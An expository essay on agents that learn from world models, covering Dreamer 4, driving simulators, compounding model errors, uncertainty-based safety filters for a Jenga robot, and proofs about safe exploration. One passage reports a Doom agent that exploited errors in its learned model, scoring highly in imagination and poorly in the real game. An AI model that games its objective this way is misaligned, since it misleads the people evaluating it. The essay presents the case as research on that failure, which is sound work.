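In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested how much an agent can learn from recordings without ever acting. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Dreamer 4 first learned from 2,541 hours of video of paid players, with a record of their actions, to predict the next frames from the previous ones and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict which situations earn a reward. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, where reinforcement learning adjusted its policy according to the predicted rewards. It played the real game only in the final test.

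The agent obtained diamonds in about seven of 1,000 hour-long test games (0.7%). It made an iron pickaxe, which a player needs to mine diamonds, in 29% of games, while an imitator based on a large pretrained model did so in 11%. The gain from imagined practice was largest for the hardest steps. Every agent trained with an earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds, but they had to act in the game for up to 100 million steps. Those steps only use electricity in a game, but a robot learning this way would have to act in a real kitchen, where its mistakes could do damage.

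In the experiment, the world model also got most of its knowledge from watching, and a little information about actions connected that knowledge to the agent's controls. When Hafner and colleagues gave the model the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it still gained 85% to 100% of the accuracy that the full set of actions added, depending on the measure. In another test, the model saw actions only from the game's ordinary landscape and had to predict their effects in two strange regions that it had seen only in video without actions. It still gained about 76% to 80% of the added accuracy. When the model had no video of one of those regions, its predictions there were poor.

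The recordings have to include failures. Hafner and colleagues trained the policy partly on clips in which players completed a task, but they did not train the world model on these selected clips, "to avoid optimistic generations". A world model trained only on successes would generally predict good outcomes, whatever the player did. So Dreamer 4 did not need accidents of its own, but it benefited from the recorded mistakes of human players.

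### Making rare dangers on purpose

Even a large collection of recordings of real driving contains too few accidents and near misses for a policy to learn much from them. *World Engine* (2026) describes a way to create more from the few that exist. A policy first learns by imitating ordinary driving. The system then has it plan a path through each recorded scene and checks whether the path would hit anything or leave the road. Most scenes pass, and the system rebuilds those that fail as realistic, interactive simulations.

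A second model gives the other road users new behaviour, so that one scene can become hundreds. The designers can make these scenes more dangerous, for instance by making another car cut in or by favouring movements that come close to a collision. They then train the driving policy on these variations, with extra weight on the moments when it failed or nearly failed. They also keep training it on ordinary driving and penalise large departures from its original behaviour, so that it can still drive normally.

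This practice reduced the rate of collisions in simulation by up to 45.5% for a commercial driving system that had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of recordings, but more than half of the collisions remained. On a public benchmark, it helped more with rare dangers than doubling the recorded driving did. In the real-world test, nobody had to take over during a 200 km drive, but that distance is far too short to show a low crash rate.

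World Engine starts from scenes that somebody has driven through. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has announced a simulator that does not need such scenes (Waymo, 2026). It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and it produces both camera images and readings for Waymo's laser sensors. Engineers can ask it for a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry facing the wrong way or an elephant in the road, even if no Waymo car has ever encountered one.

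General video can be used to predict how a hazard such as an elephant looks and moves, and the people who filmed it took whatever risk there was. Engineers still have to supply the judgement. A simulated elephant may look right but behave wrongly, and the announcement shows striking examples without measuring whether practice with one helps with a real elephant.

### The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours

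LeCun has argued for years that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while machines need vastly more, because the teenager has a world model. The teenager knows that driving off a cliff is a bad idea without having to try it. The figures for the systems described here fit the first part of the argument, that machines need far more practice than a teenager.

| Learner | Driving it learned from | What it also had |
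|---|---|---|
| Teenager | About 20 hours of practice | 16 years of experience, instruction, a fear of injury |
| Chen and colleagues' network | About 69 hours, simulated | Lane maps, exact positions of other traffic, a hand-written reward |
| *openpilot 0.11* | About 41,700 hours | Human drives as a standard to return to |
| *World Engine*, commercial version | More than 80,000 hours | A reward for safety, comfort and progress |

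The teenager has learned from much more than twenty hours of driving practice. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours and has spent many of them walking, cycling, falling over, throwing things and riding in cars. Adults have explained traffic lights, drunk drivers and black ice. During lessons, an instructor sits in the next seat and can often brake. This supports LeCun's view that prior knowledge makes the difference, but it does not show how much of that knowledge is a predictive model and how much is rules, habits and inherited fear.

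The teenager in LeCun's example is also not a safe driver after 20 hours. Many American states require 40 or 50 hours of supervised practice before a licence, and new drivers crash most often in their first months of driving alone. A fairer version of the example is that a teenager learns to operate a car in 20 hours without a serious accident, then learns to drive safely over several years, and sometimes has a serious accident during those years.

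Only two entries in the chart of hours are on a human scale, and one is the network from Chen and colleagues. It needed little more driving than the teenager because it was given a map, the positions of every other car, and the form of the equations for how a car turns. Building in this knowledge by hand reduced the driving the network needed, much as what a teenager learns in childhood reduces the driving they need.

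Machines have become good drivers in the places where they operate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study covering about 50 million miles (80 million km). Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's own figure of 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

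Machines can therefore now drive as safely as people, though they needed far more experience to get there. This suggests that a company can make up for inefficient learning with enough recordings and computing power. It doesn't refute LeCun's point about world models, since Waymo says its software also drives billions of miles in simulation.

Driverless cars still have trouble with situations that a person would probably recognise. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo suspended driverless rides on freeways across the United States in November 2026. Its cars had been involved in repeated incidents in construction zones, and California's regulators had intervened and called them an "imminent hazard". Roadworks are common, but each is laid out differently. Cars can have an excellent average crash rate and still be dangerous in one kind of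 situation, and the regulators apparently did not want to wait for more incidents before acting.

### Which costs disappear

Chen and colleagues' method can predict that a car would hit a queue without any car having hit it, in CARLA or anywhere else. Copying what one car learns to the others prevents even more accidents. If each of 1,000 cars had to have its own accident to learn about a danger, there would be 1,000 accidents, but cars that share one policy need at most one. Human drivers can warn each other but can't copy their skills to new drivers, so every generation of teenagers has its own crashes.

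In other cases, the knowledge still came from harm, but the harm happened earlier and to others. An engineer can write the penalty for hitting a pedestrian as a single line in a reward function, without any experiment, because cars have been killing pedestrians for more than a century. The inborn part of the monkeys' fear and the rats' taste for salt likewise came from harm to earlier animals. Using this knowledge again does not add to that harm.

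The harm to other people today is harder to dismiss. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, the 50 million miles in the independent study included about 64 crashes. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so the public was safer on average. But the people in those 64 crashes had not all chosen to take part, and the company can use what happened to them to improve its cars. Most of these lessons come without an accident that the software caused. Still, a driverless car that learns from its crashes is learning from accidents, much as a pedestrian learns by being hit, and the person hurt may be someone else.

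## What happens when the model of the world is wrong

Looking ahead prevents an accident only if the prediction is accurate enough to lead to the safe choice. Suppose a pedestrian needs five seconds to cross a road. If a car is three seconds away and the pedestrian's model predicts four, the pedestrian still waits. If the car is 4.5 seconds away and the model predicts 5.5, the error is the same size, but the pedestrian steps out in front of the car. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, calls an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant choice in this way. The survey also cites research in which better one-step predictions did not reliably lead to better control, so high average accuracy is weak evidence of safety.

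Errors in the model can come from gaps in the data or from changes in the world, and they can build up over a long prediction. A planner that searches for the best-looking outcome tends to choose plans that look good because of these errors.

### Errors that build up

Each step of a rollout builds on the last, so an early mistake affects everything after it. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong and mistakes never cancel out, 18% of rollouts are wrong after 10 steps (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 64% after 50. Small errors also grow with time. If a pedestrian thinks a car is going 50 km/h when it is going 60, their estimate of its position is off by 2.8 m after one second and 14 m after five.

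Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, worked out how far a policy's real performance can fall below what a model predicts:

true return ≥ predicted return − 2γ*r*_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4*r*_max ε_π/(1 − γ)

The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ, and *r*_max is the largest reward in one step. The model's error in a single prediction is ε_m, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its true probability. In the same way, ε_π measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data.

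The first fraction contains a square because errors accumulate. If the policy has not changed, ε_π is zero. The chance that the rollout has departed from reality by step *t* is at most *t*ε_m, and after a departure the predicted reward at each step can be wrong by up to 2*r*_max. The discounted errors add up to at most 2*r*_max ε_m(γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …), which equals 2γ*r*_max ε_m/(1 − γ)².

With rewards of at most 1, a model error ε_m of 0.02 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent looks about ten steps ahead. The return can't exceed 10, and the model may overestimate it by up to 3.6. With a γ of 0.99, the agent looks about a hundred steps ahead. The return can't exceed 100, but the possible overestimate is 396, so the guarantee is uninformative. Even with a γ of 0.9, a policy change ε_π of 0.05 raises the possible overestimate to 23.6, which is again more than the maximum return.

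These are worst cases, and Janner and colleagues consider the analysis too pessimistic. They shortened the rollouts, so that the agent starts each one from a state it has really visited and simulates only *k* steps from there, however long the task is. Under worst-case assumptions about the model's error on a new policy, the formula for this method still gives the best guarantee when *k* is zero, which means not using the model at all. The researchers then measured that error and found that it grew as the policy changed, but more slowly the more data the model had trained on. With the measured error in the formula, a few simulated steps can give a better guarantee than none.

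Their experiments on simulated robots supported this. With a four-legged robot, their method learned as much in 300,000 real steps as a model-free method did in 3 million. For a one-legged hopper, the best schedule gradually lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

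A fixed rollout length is crude because a model may be accurate in one place and poor in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes a method that ends each rollout when it leaves the region where the model's predictions are sufficiently certain. Similarly, a pedestrian might predict ten seconds ahead on a straight, empty road but only one second ahead at a busy junction. But Wang and colleagues point out that a rollout can be useful for learning and still be too short to include a later danger.

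Even a single imagined step can mislead an agent that learns from imagined experience. Such an agent adjusts the value of a real state towards the value of the imagined state that follows it. If the imagined state can't occur, real experience never corrects its value. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call these hallucinated values. They propose running the model backwards. The agent starts from a real state, imagines what could have led to it, and uses the real state's value to update the imagined earlier one. A model error then mostly affects the value of a state that may never occur. In a small world designed to test this, an imperfect model caused three existing methods to fail, but not the backward method. The researchers found the same pattern in three standard tasks.

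### A planner that finds the errors

Errors in a model do more harm when an agent plans with it than when the agent acts at random, because a planner picks the action with the best prediction. A prediction can be the best because the action is good or because the model is too optimistic about it. The more candidates the planner compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 candidates looks about 1.5 better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 looks about 3.2 better.

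The same applies to safety checks. If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing to predict each accident, and a planner considers 100 fatal ways of dashing in front of a car, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will look safe. If dashing saves time, the planner will choose one that looks safe.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in a paper also called *World Models*, saw an agent exploit its model in this way. In a scenario from the video game Doom, the agent had to survive in a room where monsters shoot fireballs. It scored one point for each time step it stayed alive, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The world model first learned from 10,000 rounds of random play to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the agent would die. The researchers then trained a very small controller only inside these predictions, which they call a dream.

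In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. These movements did not work in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber made the dream harder to exploit by adding randomness, which they controlled with a setting called temperature. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 rounds of the real game.

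| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the world model predicted almost perfect survival for a policy that died slightly sooner than the random agent. This was not purely exploitation, because the imagined monsters never fired at this temperature, whatever the agent did, so the controller had nothing to avoid. The adversarial moves in the early experiments are a clearer example of exploitation.

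At a temperature of 1.15, the dream was random enough to be harder than the game, and practising in it worked well. When the temperature was too high, the controller couldn't learn much. The researchers had to find the right temperature by testing in the real game, which is harmless in Doom but would be dangerous with a real car.

A policy does not always exploit its model's errors. Janner and colleagues checked for this in their hopper task and found that predicted returns closely matched real ones. In their other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. They think short rollouts gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

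### Hazards missing from the data

Random play in Doom produces plenty of deaths for a model to learn from, but recordings of robots usually contain few failures. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a robot arm's world model on Jenga, in which a player pulls a block from a wooden tower and puts it on top. Their 720 recordings consisted of 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. The tower can fall in many more ways than those 90 failures show.

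A model with such a gap can still predict ordinary-looking scenes. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area in the training data. When the model imagined the car driving into the area, it predicted that the car would suddenly be in a safe place elsewhere. The model had learned to produce scenes like those in its training data, all of which were safe. A planner relying on these predictions would drive the car into the forbidden area.

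Ordinary driving data has the same kind of gap. A 2026 student project at Carnegie Mellon University analyzed 103,173 driving scenes used to train a planner called RAP and found no hard braking. The strongest deceleration was 4.84 m/s². At that rate, a car traveling at 50 km/h needs 20 m to stop, not counting reaction time, compared with 13.8 m at the 7 m/s² used earlier for a driver's stopping distance.

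The students then inserted jaywalking pedestrians into camera images from 144 scenes and checked whether RAP planned to stop. At 3 m/s, it planned to stop in 70 scenes, although the car could have stopped in all 144. It planned to stop in 11 scenes at 7.5 m/s and in almost none at 13.1 m/s. When the students changed RAP's input to indicate that the car was already braking at 2 m/s², it planned to stop in 139 scenes at 3 m/s. They conclude that RAP perceives the pedestrians and can plan a stop, but has not learned from its data to brake for them.

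The gap in the data probably explains part of the failure, but perception may also contribute. RAP responded to groups of pedestrians more than twice as often as to single pedestrians (29.5% against 12.8%), which suggests that it partly reacts to how much of the image the pedestrians fill. The braking signal may also have made RAP plan to stop whether or not anyone was in the road. RAP outputs a path without comparing imagined outcomes, so the experiment shows how missing hazards affect learned drivers in general.

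### A world that has changed

A model can also be right when an agent learns it and wrong later. Visitors to London who look the wrong way first, for example, are following a rule that has worked for them thousands of times at home. (An AI agent that takes a real computer system for a test makes a related mistake about which world it is in.)

People who listen for engines can similarly fail to notice quiet cars. *New Risk Situations Related to Low Noise from Electric Vehicles* explains that traffic noise comes mainly from tyres above about 30 km/h and from engines at lower speeds. The rule "no engine noise, no car" therefore fails when an electric car, or a hybrid running on its battery, moves slowly through car parks and side streets, where people are most likely to walk in front of it.

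Accident data from the years before warning sounds fit this explanation. In *Pedestrian safety on the road to Net Zero*, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found that electric and hybrid cars in Great Britain hit 5.16 pedestrians per 100 million miles between 2013 and 2017, compared with 2.40 for petrol and diesel cars. They also cite an American study from 2000–2007, in which the odds of injuring a pedestrian were 35% higher for electric and hybrid cars. An earlier British study found a lower rate for electric and hybrid cars, but it counted casualties per registered car rather than per mile.

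The difference has since disappeared for fully electric cars. The University of Leeds's *EVs just as safe for pedestrians* (2025) reports 57.8 pedestrian casualties per billion miles for electric cars and 58.9 for conventional ones from 2019 to 2023. The rate for electric cars had earlier been 137.2, according to Y94's *Electric vehicles are no more dangerous to pedestrian than gas cars* (2025). The fall coincided with a rule, in force from 2019, that new electric cars must make an artificial sound at low speeds. If the sounds caused the fall, they did so by making pedestrians' old model roughly true again, so pedestrians did not have to be taught a new one.

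The warning sounds may not be the whole explanation. Hybrids still had a rate of 120.1. Zia Wadud, who carried out the Leeds study, suggests in *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* (2025) that quietness is one reason, since many older hybrids make no warning sound. But many British taxis are hybrids. Taxis cover three to four times the distance of a private car, so the study may have underestimated hybrids' mileage, and they drive mostly in towns, where they meet more pedestrians per mile. Early buyers of electric cars may also have driven more in towns than later buyers.

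The rates from the two British studies are not comparable. BMJ Group's *Risk greater in urban areas* gives the petrol and diesel mileage in the earlier study as 3 trillion miles over five years, while the University of Leeds gives about 250 billion miles a year for all cars. Only the comparison between types of car within each study is informative.

### Measuring ignorance

An agent that could recognise when its model was unreliable could avoid acting on it. Seo and colleagues built a system for the Jenga robot that tries to do this:

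1. A world model learns from the recordings to predict the next state, in compressed form, and to recognise a failure.
2. Five small networks learn from the same recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. Their disagreement indicates how little the recordings reveal about that action.
3. Recordings that the researchers held back from training set a threshold for disagreement.
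4. The system counts any imagined step above the threshold as a failure, whatever the world model predicts.
5. By practising in imagination, the system learns which states lead to failure whatever the robot does, and which action keeps the robot furthest from failure.
6. When the robot is about to act, the system lets the action through if it looks safe and predictable. Otherwise, it substitutes the safest action it knows. If that action is also above the threshold, the robot stops.

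The five networks have to separate ignorance from chance. Suppose a driver gives way to pedestrians half the time. Five good models will all predict a 50% chance, and although none of them can predict what the driver will do, they agree. At an unfamiliar junction, three models might be certain that the driver will give way and two certain that the driver won't. The average prediction, 60%, is almost as uncertain as before, but this time the models lack knowledge. Seo and colleagues measure the difference as

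ignorance = uncertainty of the averaged prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

For the first driver, the two terms are equal and the ignorance is zero. At the unfamiliar junction, each separate prediction is certain, so all the uncertainty counts as ignorance.

The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction. They held back 30 recordings of the Jenga task and, for each one, found the level that 90% of its disagreement values stayed below. They used the 28th smallest of these levels as the threshold. If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps will be below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee an alarm in unfamiliar ones.

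The fourth step makes the predictions pessimistic. The safety theorem of Thomas and colleagues assumes the worst state in a calibrated set, while Seo and colleagues simply treat ignorance as an accident. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a state is then

safety of a state = the smaller of (its own margin from failure, the safety of the best next state the robot can reach)

A negative value marks the state as irrecoverable, at least as far as the model can tell.

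### What the Jenga robot's filter achieved

Seo and colleagues first tested the method on the simulated car. In one test, all 1,000 training drives were safe and none entered the forbidden area, but the filter still recognised 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. Raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states, because the model tends to predict familiar scenes even when it is wrong.

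They then simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They tested each filter with the same policy and 1,000 random starting positions.

| What the filter avoided | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ignorance | 72% | 20% | 8% |
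| Known failures and uncertainty of any kind | 54% | 18% | 28% |

A filter that avoided unfamiliar situations as well as known failures reduced failures by a third compared with one that avoided only known failures. It did so by intervening in about 38% of cases instead of 7%. Recorded failures were still useful, because a version that learned only from successes and treated every failure as unfamiliar failed in 28% of its attempts.

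The researchers replayed 50 sequences of movements that had made the real Jenga tower collapse. The tower collapsed less often with the new filter than with one that avoided only known failures. The robot continued when the target block had a new colour but the predictions remained reliable, and it stopped when the scene looked very different from its training data.

### A model's knowledge boundary

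Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, train an agent on rollouts imagined by a world model. They call the region where the model makes reliable predictions its knowledge boundary. They use disagreement among five networks to try to get the agent to ignore rollouts that stray too far beyond this boundary.

Disagreement normally rises the further ahead the agent imagines, so one fixed threshold would penalise every long rollout. The system therefore keeps a running average and standard deviation of disagreement at each imagined step. It flags any step where disagreement is more than two standard deviations above that step's average. The agent doesn't learn from a rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged.

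The agent also receives a reward for visiting states where the networks disagree, because it can collect informative data there. Seo and colleagues' robot avoids such states. Both uses make sense, but seeking out these states is much safer in a simulator than on a road.

On a simulated motorway, Liu and colleagues compared their method with DreamerV3, the world-model agent it builds on. After 100,000 training steps, their agent had a higher average reward (476 against 375) and drove further (502 m against 391 m). Its crashes were also worse, with a crash intensity 25% higher (3,064 against 2,449). It braked about a third as much, which the researchers take as a sign of stable and efficient driving. Given the crashes, it may have braked too little.

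The method made the agent better at collecting reward. But removing unreliable predictions doesn't make an agent careful if it gains more reward from driving farther than it loses by crashing. The extra distance may account for some of the increase in crash intensity, but it can't be the main reason for the differences between methods, because agents that drove less than 100 m had crash intensities between 2,419 and 3,930.

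### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal errors they share, and networks that learn from the same recordings share the gaps and biases in them. Five visitors from Paris at a London kerb would all look left, the wrong way, so their agreement would not be evidence that the road was clear. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a situation that resembles the training data, and that their five networks are separate from the world model and may not reflect its real uncertainty.

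Changes in the world are especially difficult to handle. A slow electric car sounds the same as an empty road, so a model based on sound receives a familiar input and makes a confident prediction. The guarantee behind the threshold also no longer applies, because it covers only new data from the same source as before.

An agent can detect such a change by comparing its predictions with what happens next. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which this comparison revealed unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. But the agent can make the comparison only after it acts, so it has to survive the first action whose outcome it predicted wrongly. It also has to find the cause of the error. A late sensor reading, or a command that the robot did not carry out as planned, can produce the same mismatch as a faulty model, and retraining on the wrong explanation would make the model worse.

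Searching can make an uncertainty estimate unreliable in the same way it makes a prediction unreliable. Wang and colleagues point out that estimates that are right on average can still be wrong for the plans a planner selects, because it keeps selecting the most attractive predictions. They also cite work in which unreliable uncertainty estimates impaired performance.

### When caution stops everything

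In the block-pulling test, the filter that avoided uncertainty of any kind had the fewest failures, but it also had fewer safe successes than no filter at all. It treated ordinary randomness as danger and left more than a quarter of its attempts unfinished. Even a good measure of ignorance can't distinguish unfamiliar dangers from unfamiliar but harmless places. In another test with the simulated car, driving past the edge of the picture was safe but unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues kept the filter from becoming too cautious by tracking the car's true position and switching off the penalty beyond the edge, so they had to supply by hand information that the model didn't have.

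Stopping is a good last resort for a robot arm beside a wooden tower, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a pedestrian who becomes uncertain halfway across a road shouldn't stand still. They need to notice their ignorance while they still have a safe alternative, which the pedestrian has at the kerb. Seo and colleagues' method assumes a safe and familiar starting point for the same reason, and they don't claim that it prevents every failure.

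### What researchers have yet to measure

Wang and colleagues' October 2026 survey finds evidence for each step from a faulty prediction to an accident, but few studies that follow all the steps. Few of the reviewed works measure both how confident a model is about dangerous actions and how risky the resulting plans are. Studies of confidence usually report averages over all predictions, which rare hazards hardly affect.

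Training a model on new data can correct old errors, but it can also introduce errors in predictions that used to be correct. To test whether agents keep their skills after an update, researchers have mostly measured the reward the agents earn. Wang and colleagues note that this does not show whether the agents still avoid the same dangers.

Accidents with real robots are also hard to explain. Researchers often record what the robot did but not what its model predicted, which alternatives the planner evaluated, or which command the motors received. Without those records, they can't tell whether the model was wrong, the planner failed to use a correct prediction, or the robot braked too late.

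## Whether a dangerous world can be learned without any accident

The Jenga robot learned from 720 recordings and could stop when its models disagreed. An agent with no recordings, no safe way to stop and nobody to ask is much worse off, and several proofs show how little anyone can guarantee about it.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other always gives 0. The buttons look alike, the agent has pressed neither before, and it cannot undo its choice. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses this as its "HeavenHell" example, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

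No rule for choosing does well in every version of this world. Suppose a rule leads the agent to press the left button, and left is heaven. If the two outcomes were swapped and nothing else changed, the agent would see exactly the same things before its first press, so it would still press left and go to hell. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent would still have the same information. A world model doesn't help either, since a model that predicts heaven on the left is right in one world and wrong in the other. An agent that tosses a coin goes to hell half the time in both worlds.

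Theorists measure such losses as regret, which is the total reward a reference policy would have collected from the same starting point minus the total the agent collected. If the reference is the best policy, pressing the wrong button gives a regret of 1,000 after 1,000 steps, and tossing a coin gives 500 on average. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent whose regret is the square root of the number of steps has lost 100 after 10,000 steps (0.01 per step) and 1,000 after a million (0.001 per step). In hell, regret grows by 1 at every step, so it is linear. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) notes that linear regret is the worst case for general environments, because an agent can fall into a trap and never get out.

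It may seem unfair to blame an agent for a guess it had no way of improving. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* therefore suggests counting a press of the wrong button as one wrong decision, however bad the consequences. A related standard, asymptotic optimality, requires the agent to eventually do as well as is still possible from its current situation. This standard is so lenient that an agent in hell meets it, since all its actions are now equally good.

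### Why trying everything is fatal

Even the lenient standard is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under one assumption about the true environment, any agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate is destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An incapacitated agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with more than a negligible chance. That would be a large loss of ability for a person or an autopilot, because almost anything powerful enough to be useful can also kill.

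The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a pedestrian with this guarantee crosses the road blindfolded exactly seven times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Now consider a second world that is identical except that an eighth blindfolded crossing brings the highest possible reward for ever. A computer could simulate this world, so the guarantee covers it. But the pedestrian sees the same things in both worlds, so they never make the eighth crossing in the second world either. They keep missing the highest reward there and never become optimal, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument applies to any finite number of crossings, so the pedestrian must keep crossing blindfolded for ever.

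If each blindfolded crossing has at least a 1% chance of killing the pedestrian, the chance of surviving 500 of them is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. That chance goes to zero as the crossings continue, so the pedestrian is almost certain to be killed eventually unless the dangerous crossings stop.

The assumption about the true environment is that it contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose rewards come arbitrarily close to the maximum and stay there. If it did contain one, an agent already getting nearly the maximum reward would lose almost nothing by leaving the blindfold alone. The three best-known agents with a guarantee of this kind take the same risks whether or not the assumption holds.

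The theorem gives no time by which the disaster must happen. An agent can try dangerous things less and less often, so one that runs for ten years might well survive that long. But the guarantee that it becomes optimal also holds only in the limit of infinite time, so it doesn't ensure that the agent becomes optimal within those ten years.

### Whether universal optimality is worth having

One reply is that an agent shouldn't have to be optimal in every computable world. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) had already doubted that even a weaker, averaged form of this standard was good. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap where the best policy is simple and the rewards are terrible. They also pointed out that BayesExp, an agent designed to meet it, must take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful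 or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues largely agree, and take their theorem as a reason to look for goals other than asymptotic optimality. As a child, one of them wondered whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Refusing to test it means giving up asymptotic optimality, but it is plainly the right decision.

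A Bayesian agent can make the same decision by calculation. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible world. It updates these probabilities as it learns, and explores only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the moment never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up on the action for good, which may be a mistake.

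A bad prior can stop a Bayesian agent from exploring at all. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from some fixed policy leads to hell. In one version, the agent is 91% sure of hell, so departing is worth at most 0.09, and the agent sticks to any policy with an expected value above 0.1. It never finds evidence against its belief, because the worlds with and without hell look the same to an agent that never departs from the policy. Such an agent can go on predicting only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half of them right. The pedestrian whose single accident lowered the value of crossing to −99.1 was stuck in a similar way, but the dogmatic agent gets stuck without having any accident.

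### The circle in safe exploration

To learn an accurate model of the hazards, an agent has to enter states that may be unsafe. Latyshev and colleagues point out that it could avoid every such state only if it had complete knowledge of the hazards in advance. Ruling out the violations that constrained reinforcement learning allows therefore requires an assumption that Heaven or Hell doesn't make.

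Most theory assumes that errors are reversible, for example because the environment resets after every episode or because every state can be reached from every other. The 2016 paper on Thompson sampling uses a weaker condition, recoverability. It means that an agent could follow the worst policy for a long time, switch to the best one, and still obtain most of what it would have obtained by following the best policy from the start. Under such conditions, an agent can try each option and learn from the result. These conditions hold by design in a simulator but not on a street with real cars.

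An agent can also learn without an accident if it has prior knowledge, whatever the source, or help from somebody who knows which button is which. Similarity between situations can help, because an agent that knows one situation is safe can infer something about similar ones, but it isn't enough alone. It doesn't help with the two buttons, because the agent has no similar situation to infer from. Even where similarity holds, the agent needs some initial knowledge, so the proofs combine similarity with help or a safe starting point.

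### Why help and similarity are still not enough

An agent that asks a mentor before every action is as safe as the mentor, but it never becomes independent. It is harder to ask less and less often without having an accident. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that this is impossible in general, even if the mentor never makes a mistake and similar situations carry similar risks.

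The proof uses a world with many unrelated things to learn. Suppose that situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections, and that a separate coin toss has decided which of two actions is correct in each, so knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. The risk of catastrophe from the wrong action rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which allows the correct action to change between sections without a sudden jump in danger.

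Suppose the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. It never finds out, because it could only observe whether a catastrophe happened. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but over a million steps the agent's chance of surviving falls to roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have survived. In the general proof, as the run gets longer, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps, and the agent's chance of survival goes to zero.

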